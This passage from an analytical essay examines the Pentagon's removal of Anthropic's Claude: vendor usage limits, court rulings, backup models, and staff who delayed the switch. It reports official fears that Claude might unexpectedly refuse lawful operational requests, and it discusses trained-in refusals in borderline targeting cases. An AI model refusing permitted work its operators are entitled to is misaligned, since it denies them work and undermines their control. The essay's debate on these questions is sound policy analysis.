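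Accounts of the new models also conflict. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. Reuters's sources had said that users considered Claude superior, and one contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. The accounts may both be accurate, since the models changed in the several months between them and a fast model can also be inconsistent. Neither account includes an error rate, which a headquarters would need to decide how many of the new model's summaries to check.

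### Who controls a fielded model

Michael told CBS News that law and Pentagon policy already barred domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that at some level people had to trust the military. In his view, the two prohibitions added nothing useful and gave a company a say it should not have. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions. The unnamed official who spoke to Axios in February objected on more practical grounds, saying that the prohibited categories had a large grey area and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use or have Claude unexpectedly block one.

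Amodei replied that the limits "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". This seems right for most staff work. In the launcher example, a person decides whether to strike and the target is an enemy vehicle, so neither prohibition applies and Anthropic has no part in the decision.

The distinction is harder to maintain in borderline cases. Suppose a base under attack wants a language model to rank incoming drones for guns that will then fire without human approval. The drones have no crews, but people may be standing under them. If the officer in charge has to ask the company whether this counts as lethal autonomous warfare, the company's answer is very close to an operational decision, even though the contract only describes an area of use. If the government may interpret the clause itself during the attack and argue with the company afterwards, the chain of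 command is intact. The disagreement is therefore largely about who interprets a limit during an operation.

It also depends on how the limit takes effect. If Anthropic has no kill switch for deployed models, as it told the appeals court, it could hardly enforce a contract clause during a battle. But a refusal trained into the model takes effect automatically. A unit can prepare for such refusals by trying borderline requests before an operation, listing the ones the model refuses, and treating each as a function that may be unavailable.

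Changing suppliers may not end the dispute over terms of use. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to let the military use their tools for any lawful purpose, but Michigan Public reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the day of Trump's order that he shared Anthropic's "red lines". A supplier that accepts broad terms today may also ask for narrower ones when its contract is up for renewal.

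In this case the customer ended the arrangement. Amodei offered to help with a smooth transition and said it was a priority that forces not lose important tools during major combat operations. Planners who worry about a supplier switching off its model should therefore also ask how long each function would keep working if their own government banned the supplier.

### The courts

The Pentagon had acted under two laws, and the courts treated them differently. In August a federal court in California ruled that the department could not ban Anthropic's models (Deutscher 2026, *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law, a 2018 statute on the security of government purchasing. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion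 that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to do so (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Nearly nine months after the first order, the removal could still be reversed. A unit in that position should remove the model as ordered but keep its tested prompts and its record of the model's errors, because it would need both if the courts or the government allowed Claude to be used again.

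### A second model and people to cover the gap

Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any one supplier can fall behind. He was right, but a second supplier's model is much less useful if nobody has tried the unit's workflows on it.

Suppose the imaginary targeting cell has 30 workflows built on one language model, and the technical officer needs four hours to adapt and test each of them on another model. That is 120 hours, or three working weeks. If the officer has already done this for the ten most important workflows, the cell can move those to the other model the day the first model is withdrawn and finish the rest in two weeks. The officer would have to repeat some of the tests whenever either model changed.

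Having a choice of models also does not reduce the military's dependence on the Maven platform. Switching from Claude to ChatGPT does not bring back the older systems that Maven replaced.

Replacing a model restores the old volume of work, but it took the Pentagon at least seven weeks. When the cell's summariser stops, two analysts can start reading reports within minutes, but only those on the most urgent targets. A unit therefore needs the analysts to cover the time before the second model is ready. The Pentagon largely avoided that gap by leaving Claude running until it had an alternative. A commander with a compromised model could not do that, so the removal, even if it finished on time, is weak evidence that the same headquarters could have managed a sudden suspension.

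The department also had to find out where it was using Claude. Reuters reports that the department ordered contractors, including the major defense firms, to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic's products as part of phasing those products out. An inventory made after the withdrawal order was late, but still useful because the department had six months to act on it. In a suspension, the department would have to make the decisions that depend on the inventory before it was finished.

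### Users who do not want to stop

Some users delayed the transition. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. If so, they were adding to the work that would have to be rebuilt, during the months meant for reducing it. The chief information officer of an unnamed federal agency also planned to go slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would reach an agreement before the deadline. Contractors were considering whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

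All of these accounts are anonymous, and they don't show how common the delays were. One official, who thought the change wasteful, said other staff complied because "no one wants to end their career over this". The delays were understandable, because the people who waited thought the tool was good, nobody had told them it was giving wrong answers, and some expected the dispute to be resolved. An IT contractor said the department's technical staff had only just persuaded operators to become comfortable with AI.

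A suspension in the field should meet less of this resistance, since colleagues can see that the tool has drawn yellow boxes around snow-covered rocks, and a four-hour suspension is too short to wait for a court ruling. But analysts who like a tool may still consult it privately, particularly if the manual method is much slower. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer achieved as much as four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression of ordinary office work, but an order alone may not stop people from using a tool they believe is twelve times faster.

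The order to stop should therefore give the reason in one sentence and, where possible, the technical officer should block access when the order takes effect. For a longer withdrawal, the first step should be to forbid new workflows on the old model while existing ones continue. Someone should then check each week how many requests still go to the old model. The Pentagon could have used that count to track the phase-out without asking users.
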